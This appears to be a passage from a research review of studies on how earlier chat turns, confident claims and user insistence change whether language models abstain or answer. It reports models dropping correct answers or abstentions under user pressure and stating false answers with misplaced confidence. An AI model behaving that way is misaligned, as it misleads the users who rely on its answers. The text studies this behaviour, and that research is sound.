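Both drops start from 57.4% (41.0 + 16.4 and 25.0 + 32.4). In the paper's appendix, every model has identical single-shot figures for abstention and accuracy, and the caption of the abstention table labels them "accuracy". The 17 models are very unlikely to have chosen "None of the above" exactly as often as they chose the correct answer in the ordinary test. Guo and colleagues probably subtracted the rate at which abstentions survived from the models' accuracy on the original questions. The third version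 of the paper still contains the identical columns.

The paper's text points to the same mistake, because it gives conflicting abstention rates for Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. One passage reports rates near or below chance when the models saw all the choices, but a later passage gives their single-shot rates as 60% to 70%. With four choices, chance is 25%, so a model that starts near or below chance can't lose the 41.5 points reported for Llama 3 70B on the JAMA cases.

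The 32.4-point figure therefore doesn't reliably estimate how much the conversation reduced abstention, and the true drop could be much smaller for some models. The accuracy results don't have this problem. Accuracy fell below the single-shot level for 14 of the 17 models on MedQA and on the JAMA cases, and for 16 of them on MedMCQA.

Some of the fall in accuracy could come from the format. A model that guesses among four choices is right 25% of the time. If it instead guesses between two choices at each of three turns, it gets all three right only 12.5% of the time. If it guesses once and never switches, it scores 50%. This could explain why the only models whose accuracy sometimes rose had fewer than 5 billion parameters. But a lack of knowledge can't explain the results for Qwen 3 32B, which lost 40 to 60 points and ended up below chance.

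The gap between the two survival rates doesn't depend on the single-shot figures. On MedQA, the survival rate was 16 percentage points higher for correct answers than for "None of the above". On the JAMA cases, the reported drops imply a gap of 27 points for GPT-5.2, 33 for GPT-4o and 12 for the Llama model. However, models may have done worse with "None of the above" from the first turn, because recognising a correct answer among the options could be easier than noticing that it is missing.

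### "None of the above" is not an admission of ignorance

In this experiment, "None of the above" is the correct answer. A model that identifies a case of shingles can reject eczema, scabies and impetigo because it has a better diagnosis, but a model that answers "I don't know" when asked for Schlingensief's occupation has no answer of its own to compare with the user's suggestion. Madhusudhan and colleagues' test had a related problem because it combined "None of the above" and "I don't know" into one choice.

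Admissions of ignorance could be easier to overturn, because the model has no knowledge that contradicts the suggestion. It can also be reasonable for the model to take the suggestion seriously, since a user who proposes "architect" may have a reason for it. The model could say that Schlingensief may have been an architect but that it can't confirm this. Stating that he was one would be false.

In Guo and colleagues' format, the model must either keep its answer or change it, so it cannot say that it does not know. The format also gives the model sample questions with answers before the test, which may influence how readily it changes its answer.

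### Correct and wrong suggestions after an abstention

A model that never gives up an abstention would get a perfect score in the experiment above, but it would also reject correct answers suggested by users. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a two-turn version, using the questions on which a model had first chosen "None of the above" over a wrong answer. In the second turn, they offered the model either the correct answer or another wrong one.

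On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 switched to the suggested answer 92.9% of the time when it was correct and 20.1% of the time when it was wrong. Qwen 3 32B switched 47.2% of the time whether the suggestion was correct or wrong, which Guo and colleagues call blind switching. Their text gives some of these figures as MedQA results, but the appendix table lists them under the JAMA cases.

If half of a user's suggestions are correct, about 82% of the suggestions GPT-5.2 switches to will be correct. If only a quarter are correct, this share drops to about 61%. For Qwen 3 32B, this share always equals the percentage of the user's suggestions that are correct, so the model's agreement gives the user no new information.

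When calculated from switches instead of abstentions, d′ measures how well a model distinguishes correct suggestions from wrong ones. It is about 2.3 for GPT-5.2 and 0 for Qwen 3 32B. The survival rate also depends on how readily a model switches overall. A model could raise its survival rate by switching less often, but it would then also reject more correct suggestions.

In this version, each model faced only the questions on which it had first abstained, so the questions differed between models. A model that rarely abstains may do so only on its clearest cases, which could make its later choices look better. Guo and colleagues also report that larger models were more likely to accept a wrong suggestion after abstaining, so GPT-5.2's good result does not mean that size alone solves the problem.

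### A confident claim already in the chat

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* tests what happens when the chat contains a wrong answer before the model has had a chance to abstain. Four open models first answered difficult research questions without any documents. For each model, the researchers kept the questions it had answered wrongly, 709 different questions in all. They then put the model's own wrong answer back into the conversation in one of three ways:

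- The assistant gives the answer as its best guess and adds that it isn't sure.
- The assistant states, "The answer is" followed by the wrong answer.
- The user is certain of the wrong answer and asks the model to confirm it.

The model also received a set of passages and had no search tools. "Neutral" passages were related to the question but contained neither the correct answer nor the wrong one from the conversation. Nearly every answer the model gave with these passages was false, so abstaining was the best it could do.

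With neutral passages, the confident assistant turn lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 percentage points compared with the same passages without the claim. The insisting user raised the abstention rate by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5. The next table shows the percentage of questions to which each model gave a definite answer, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | No claim | Hedged assistant | Confident assistant | Insisting user |
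|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 28 | 48 | 61 | 30 |
| gpt-oss | 75 | 78 | 82 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 | 44 | 45 | 58 | 30 |
| Nemotron | 99 | 97 | 99 | 99 |

The hedged guess raised Gemma's answer rate by 20 points, even though the guess included the words "I'm not sure". For Qwen3.5, only the confident version made a clear difference. Nemotron almost never abstained, so no claim could make it abstain much less.

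The confident wording also affected which wrong answer a model gave. gpt-oss repeated the claim on 41% of the questions after the hedged guess and on 63% after the confident one. The share of questions it answered at all rose only from 78% to 82%. The confident claim mostly replaced other false answers, so measuring only abstention would have missed much of its influence.

Gemma abstained on 383 questions when it was shown no claim. When it was shown the confident claim, it still abstained on 190 of these, repeated the claim on 160, gave a different wrong answer on 31 and failed to complete 2. Gemma gave only one reply per question in each condition, so some of these changes could have happened in any rerun. The claim was also Gemma's own earlier guess, which it might sometimes have given again without seeing it. But chance would also produce changes in the other direction, so it can't account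 for the large net drop in abstention.

These results may not carry over to a chat without documents. When Gemma received a claim but no passages, it abstained on only 8.5% of the questions. When it did receive passages, it seems to have abstained mainly because they didn't contain the answer. A confident claim can't prevent many abstentions if the model rarely abstains anyway.

### When the user insists

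With neutral passages, gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 gave fewer false answers when the user insisted. The speaker and the wording changed together, and the researchers acknowledge that this apparent opposite of sycophancy may come from the request to confirm the claim as much as from the pressure. A model that finds no support for the claim can truthfully reply that it can't confirm it, and the scoring rule counts that reply as an abstention.

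The conditions also differed in the number of turns. The assistant's claims appeared in a separate turn before the user's next message. In the insisting version, a single user message contained the question, the claim and the passages, so this version shows how a model reacts to an insistent message but not to an insistent earlier turn.

A smaller comparison in the same study gave Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, this time with search tools, the same hedged sentence containing a wrong claim, from either the user or the assistant. Qwen3.5 repeated the claim 7 points more often when it came from the user, and Nemotron 7 points less often, so there was no difference on average. With 100 questions, the 95% interval for the average runs from −6 to +6 points, so a small effect in either direction remains possible. The comparison did not measure abstentions.

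When the passages do contain the answer, a user's insistence on a wrong one reduces accuracy. gpt-oss answered 94.9% of these questions correctly when the user made no claim and 82.4% when the user insisted. Of the 67 correct answers it lost, about half (34) became unnecessary abstentions, 19 became the user's claim, 12 became other wrong answers, and 2 became responses with no single answer. Nemotron's correct answers fell from 73.2% to 40.3%, mostly because it agreed with the user.

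When the passages contained the answer, Gemma, gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 repeated the assistant's earlier confident claim on at most 3% of the questions, while Nemotron did so on 27.5%. Confident claims therefore did the most harm when the model had no other basis for an answer, which is also when abstaining would be most useful.

Telling models to be careful helped only some of them. On nine questions, the researchers told three models to treat any proposed answer as a hypothesis, compare it with the evidence and abstain if the evidence was insufficient. Out of 72 replies, Nemotron's false answers fell from 39 to 25 and its abstentions rose from 2 to 13, but it gave two fewer correct answers. The small Qwen3-4B's false answers rose from 12 to 27 and its abstentions fell from 21 to 13. Qwen3.5 hardly changed. Half of these replies came from chats without a wrong claim, so the totals measure general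 caution as well as resistance to wrong claims.

### Longer pressure

In the experiments above, the user makes a handful of suggestions at most, while SPINE's simulated user keeps up the pressure for up to 25 turns. SPINE's conversations either start from a question with a false assumption or involve an unethical request. The models resisted the pressure better on the unethical requests, where they were also more likely to state the correct position in the first place.

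This difference is another reason to separate policy refusals from abstentions. A model that firmly declines to endorse a stereotype may still give in when a user keeps repeating a false claim. The models that resisted pressure best were also the most likely to return to the correct position after a partial concession. Guo and colleagues' survival rate can't measure such recoveries because their conversations end at the first switch.

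### Confidence after the user objects

A system that abstains when the model's confidence falls below a fixed threshold could withhold an answer that the model changed under pressure, but only if that confidence still indicates how likely the answer is to be correct after the user objects. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, using three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

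After the model's first answer, the user replied with one of eight kinds of objection. Some only expressed doubt, as in "Are you certain about that?" Others said most people would disagree, insulted the model or proposed a different answer. The researchers compared the model's confidence with its accuracy before and after the objection.

They sorted the answers into groups with similar confidence and calculated

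calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|,

where nₖ is the number of answers in group k and N is the total. If a model is 90% confident in every answer and gets 60% of them right, the error is 30 percentage points.

The table shows the error of three confidence measures, in percentage points, averaged over the three question sets. Stated confidence is the figure the model gives when asked. Likelihood is the average probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, and agreement is how often it gives the same answer in repeated attempts.

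| Model | Stated, before | Stated, after | Likelihood, before | Likelihood, after | Agreement, before | Agreement, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26 | 42 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 46 | 23 | 36 | 20 | 26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 33 | 16 | 21 | 32 | 35 |

Stated confidence became much less reliable for Llama and Qwen after one objection, and slightly less reliable for Gemma. The reliability of agreement between repeated answers changed less, but it was not good before the objection either.

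The calibration error doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Zhang and colleagues also plotted Llama's confidence, measured by likelihood, against its accuracy and found that the model became overconfident. In an average of 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose after the objection, Llama had changed a correct answer to a wrong one. A system that shows only answers with at least 75% confidence could therefore withhold a correct first answer and then show a wrong second one.

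Part of the effect may come from the set-up. The models had to reply to every message with one to four words and to answer yes-or-no questions with "yes" or "no". Three of the eight objections ended by asking whether the model was certain or sure. A model that stood by its answer could follow these rules by replying "yes", but the judge compared each reply with the answer to the original question and was instructed to mark irrelevant replies as wrong. Any such reply would therefore make the model look confidently wrong.

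Abstentions cause a similar problem because the prompt did not offer the option to abstain and the judge could only mark a reply as correct or incorrect. A reply that withdrew the earlier answer and said "I'm not sure" would probably count as wrong, or as confidently wrong if the model gave those words a high probability. The experiment therefore shows that these confidence scores can fail after an objection, but not whether the objection made the models abstain more or less.

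Zhang and colleagues also trained a small network to estimate, from the model's internal state, how likely each answer was to be correct. After an objection, the network's calibration error stayed below 10 points for all three models on all three sets of questions. But an estimator can be well calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, for instance if its estimate for every answer equals the average accuracy. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, reflects both calibration and the ability to make this distinction. On one set of trivia questions, the network lowered Llama's score from 22.2 to 20.0, where lower is better and a constant estimate of 50% scores 25. This improvement is modest, so withholding answers whose estimates fall below a threshold might still remove many correct answers along with the false ones.

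## Why earlier turns change the choice to answer

Earlier turns could change the choice to answer in at least four ways, several of which could happen in the same chat. The model may continue a pattern in the text, adopt the character the text gives the assistant, stay consistent with its own earlier statements, or misjudge whether it knows the answer. The evidence comes from experiments on single questions, personality, changes of mind and misleading documents. None of these experiments measured whether a model abstains on a new question after different histories, so applying their results to conversation history is an extrapolation.

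### How confidence leads to abstention

Earlier turns can make a model abstain by lowering its confidence in an answer or by raising the confidence it requires before answering. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their confidence to decide whether to answer. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and asked each one twice, adding a fifth option to abstain the second time. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen answer the first time, corrected for overconfidence.

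GPT-4o abstained more often when this confidence was low, and half the time when it was about 77%. Confidence had roughly ten times as much influence on abstention as the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant text.

GPT-4o still used its confidence poorly. When it had the option to abstain, its correct answers fell from 63.7% to 30.0% of questions and its wrong answers from 36.3% to 13.4%, so about 60% of the answers it no longer gave were correct. Yet its confidence scores separated correct answers from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.90). If it had withheld its least confident answers, over 90% of the rest would probably have been correct, instead of 69%. This may be partly because the prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

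To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the average difference in activations between 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. Subtracting this difference while the model processed new questions raised its abstention rate to as high as 66.5%, and adding it lowered the rate to as low as 7.0%. Only about half of the additional answers were correct.

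Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of this effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. However, their measure of confidence includes the probability of the abstention option, so an intervention that only made the model favour that option would also count as a change in confidence. The experiment is good evidence that an internal state controls abstention, but weaker evidence that this state is the model's confidence in its answer.

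The models' stated confidence also helped predict abstention, even after controlling for the answer's probability, although it was a poorer guide to whether the answer was correct. Abstention therefore seems to depend on something besides the evidence for an answer, and a conversation could affect that other factor without changing what the model knows.

### Continuing a pattern

If a model treats earlier replies as examples, each admission of ignorance makes another one more likely. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, shows how quickly such examples could add up. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 10% chance of abstaining corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then

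odds after the history = odds before the history × P(history | abstention) / P(history | answer).

The fraction compares how probable the history is if an abstention comes next with how probable it is if an answer comes next. Suppose the probability of abstaining starts at 10%, which is odds of 1/9, and an earlier admission of ignorance is twice as probable when an abstention comes next as when an answer does. If each admission counts as separate evidence, three admissions double the odds three times, to 8/9, which is a probability of 8/17, or 47%. Three ready answers that each halve the odds would instead lower the probability from 10% to 1.4%.

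Real models probably give less weight to each further example. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the odds rule to prompts with sample questions whose answers either fit a certain persona or don't. In its formula, the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. If the evidence in the illustration grew with the square root of that number, ten admissions would raise the probability of abstaining from 10% to about 50%, rather than 99%. The paper's examples concern personas, so it is unknown how much less weight, if any, models give to each further admission of ignorance.

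The rule also implies that the same history affects some questions more than others. If three admissions each doubled the odds of abstaining, they would raise a 1% chance to 7% and a 50% chance to 89%. A tester should therefore see the largest changes on questions where the model was already close to abstaining. Since the odds grow by the same factor on every question, the history would change the answering threshold but leave discrimination about the same.

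A more specific test would use a history in which the assistant alternates between answering and saying it doesn't know. A model that continues patterns might then abstain on every second question, even if it is easy. The other three explanations give no reason to expect this.

### Taking on a character

A language model can write in the voice of many characters, and training makes a helpful assistant its default. An assistant that has just failed to answer three questions may seem poorly informed or very cautious, and the model could continue in that character. The odds rule applies here too, but the earlier turns are now evidence about what kind of assistant is speaking, rather than about the form of the next reply.

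*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes one reason the character might change. Training may leave the assistant underspecified, like a fictional character with few fixed traits, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which Llama-2-70B talked to itself and drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds.

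*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures such drift along a direction in the model's activations that runs from its usual assistant character to other characters. It analyzes 15,000 user messages per model, taken from longer conversations. Requests for limited tasks, technical explanations and instructions kept the model close to its usual character. Questions about the model's own inner processes, emotional disclosures and some creative writing tasks moved it away.

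The model's position along this direction depended mainly on the latest user message, and much less on its position before that message. This is evidence against a lasting change of character. A question about Schlingensief's occupation is a limited, factual request, so it should return the model to its usual character even after an unusual conversation.

But the direction measures how closely the model resembles its usual assistant character, not how readily it admits ignorance. A model could remain a typical assistant and still become more cautious. It is also unclear whether drifting from that character would make a model abstain more or less often. Chat training teaches models to admit ignorance when they act as the assistant, so drift could lead to more false answers.

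A tester can vary how much the earlier admissions of ignorance reveal about the assistant to see whether the model infers a character from them or only continues a pattern. Not knowing the capital of France suggests a much less informed assistant than not knowing Ida Noddack's occupation. If the model infers a character, it should abstain more on later questions after the admission about France, whereas the two admissions should have about the same effect if it only continues a pattern. However, the model may recognise the admission about France as a mistake and not follow it, which would complicate the comparison.

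### Staying consistent with earlier statements

A model's confidence in an answer can rise simply because the chat already shows that answer as its own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice from a second, fictitious model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%, and let it change its answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or gave no recommendation. The researchers left the first answer visible in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

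The table shows how often the model changed its first answer.

| Condition | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Contradicting advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| All kinds of advice, visible answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

When the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size, its effect disappeared. This is good evidence that the model was not just giving extra weight to any answer in the chat.

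In a separate task, the model had to pick the even number out of two, and the researchers replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed this planted answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its own correct answers 8.8% of the time. Consistency may therefore matter less when the model can easily recognise an earlier mistake.

In the experiment, Gemma also overreacted to contradiction. Suppose it is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses the other option. The odds in favour of its first answer should be multiplied by 0.3/0.7, falling from 4 to about 1.7, which is a probability of 63%. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as it should have, which in this example would be a drop to about 37%. Agreeing advice moved its confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have.

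An adviser who is right 50% of the time on a choice between two options provides no information. Yet after advice from such an adviser, Gemma changed its hidden earlier answer more often than not when it had been less than 77% confident. This sensitivity to advice could help explain why a user's objection can overturn a correct answer.

This experiment does not directly test the effect of earlier admissions of ignorance, because the model had no option to abstain and the second question was always the same as the first. Consistency is a plausible reason for a model to repeat "I don't know" when the user asks the same question again, or to repeat an early guess in a later calculation. It is a poor explanation for an effect between unrelated questions, because a model that has said it doesn't know Noddack's occupation can name Schlingensief's without contradicting itself. The exception is when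 the model has made a general statement such as "I know very little about German culture."

### Misjudging what the model knows

Earlier turns could also disturb the internal signals that normally affect whether a model answers. The activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, contain features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts. Some features promote replies such as "I can't answer that" and are active by default when the model acts as the assistant. Features for familiar people and subjects suppress them. For example, a question about which sport Michael Jordan plays activates the features for a familiar person, so the model answers "basketball". An invented name such as Michael Batkin doesn't activate those features, so the model replies that it has no record of him.

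Artificially activating the features for a familiar subject makes the model name a sport for Batkin, apparently at random. The model can fail in a similar way without intervention when it has learned a person's name but little else about them. It named a famous paper that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did not write when asked for one of his papers. The features for a familiar subject were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer.

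These features are only part of the mechanism. Researchers had to change them by large amounts to affect the replies, and activating the features for unknown names did not make the model abstain on the question about Jordan.

Ferrando and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, also found directions that reflect whether a model recognises a subject. By changing activations along these directions, they could make a model decline questions about familiar subjects or invent details about unfamiliar ones. They found the directions using the base model, but the same directions also controlled abstention in the chat version, so chat training may have reused an existing signal. Changing activations along the directions also interfered with the parts of the model that carry facts about the subject to the end of the prompt, so a disturbed signal might affect recall as well as the decision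 to abstain.

These results suggest how a conversation could cause false answers. If the user mentions Schlingensief several times without saying anything about him, the model could start to treat his name as familiar, which could suppress its default response of saying it does not know. The model would then guess his occupation. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments either changed activations directly or used single questions.

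There is also evidence that false information in the context can mislead a model without making it less certain. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) use "confabulation" to mean fluent but false output. They asked three open models 3,000 questions with no passage, with a correct passage, and with a passage rewritten to support a wrong answer, and collected 15 replies to each question from each model in each condition. With the misleading passages, the models got many questions wrong in nearly all 15 replies.

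The researchers then looked at questions that a model had answered mostly correctly without a passage but mostly incorrectly with a misleading one. Uncertainty stayed low or fell when the misleading passage was added, although it should have risen because the passage contradicted the model's usual answer. A system that withholds answers when this measure of uncertainty is high would therefore still have given many of these false answers.

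The evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers selected questions on which the misleading passage had already won, which probably left out many cases where the conflict made the model hesitate. They also calculated uncertainty as

K / Σ(aₖ + 1),

where a₁ to a_K are the K highest raw scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. The probabilities of the tokens depend only on the differences between these scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged but lower the calculated uncertainty, so a fall in this measure does not necessarily mean that the model is more certain of its next word.

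Zhou and colleagues also trained small classifiers to judge from a model's internal states whether its answer was correct. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the best classifier for Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.64 for the best direct measure of uncertainty, but for Gemma 3 12B a direct measure did better than every classifier. The comparison seems to have used questions without added passages, so it is unclear whether the classifiers would still work after misleading context. The study's passages were documents supplied with the question rather than earlier turns, and its main experiments did not count abstentions.

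### Tests that separate the explanations

For each explanation, the table shows how five histories should change the abstention rate on the question about Schlingensief's occupation if that explanation alone is true. Changes are relative to a matched neutral history.

| History | Pattern | Character | Consistency | Signal of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant says it doesn't know three other people's occupations | More | More | No change | No change |
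| The user quotes the same three admissions from another assistant | More | Little change | No change | No change |
| The assistant says it doesn't know who Schlingensief is | More | More | More | Unclear |
| The assistant declines three requests because of a rule | No change | More | No change | No change |
| The user mentions Schlingensief three times without giving facts about him | No change | No change | No change | Less |

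A tester can move the admissions of not knowing from the assistant's turns to the user's, changing the speaker but not the words. If abstention rises equally wherever the admissions appear, the model is probably copying the text. If it rises only when they are in the assistant's turns, character and consistency become more likely explanations, though a model could also learn to copy only assistant turns. In a cleaner version, suggested by the latitude experiment, the tester leaves every turn in place and adds a sentence to the final message. In one condition the sentence says this model wrote the earlier replies, and in the other it says another model did. The two sentences should be the same length, and the final question should stay the same.

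Changing the topic of the earlier admission tests consistency most directly. If the model has said it doesn't know about Schlingensief, a later answer about his occupation conflicts with that, whereas an admission about Noddack creates no conflict. If only the admission about Schlingensief makes the model abstain more, the model is more likely to be staying consistent than copying a pattern. The test should also include a chat that mentions Schlingensief equally often without an admission, because repeating his name could make him seem familiar, which would reduce abstention and hide part of the effect.

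If the earlier turns contain policy refusals instead of admissions of ignorance, a model that only copies should give more policy refusals but not more admissions of ignorance. A model that has taken on a cautious character might give more of both. A rise in admissions of ignorance after policy refusals would therefore be hard to explain as copying, unless the model had learned a broader pattern of not answering.

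More than one explanation may be true, so the sizes of the effects matter as well as their directions. Suppose three admissions of not knowing raise abstention by 20 percentage points when they appear in the assistant's turns, and by 8 when the user quotes the same words. Copying could account for the 8 points, but the other 12 would depend on who was speaking. Consistency is unlikely to explain those 12 points because the admissions are about other people. The remaining explanations are a change of character or copying specific to the assistant's turns.

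With an open model, the tester can also measure the signal for a familiar subject just before the reply. If earlier turns change how often the model abstains but not this signal, they probably affect the decision to answer, not the model's recognition of the subject. Ling and colleagues found that the probability of the "Unknown" option rose sharply only in the last layers, which would fit such a late effect.
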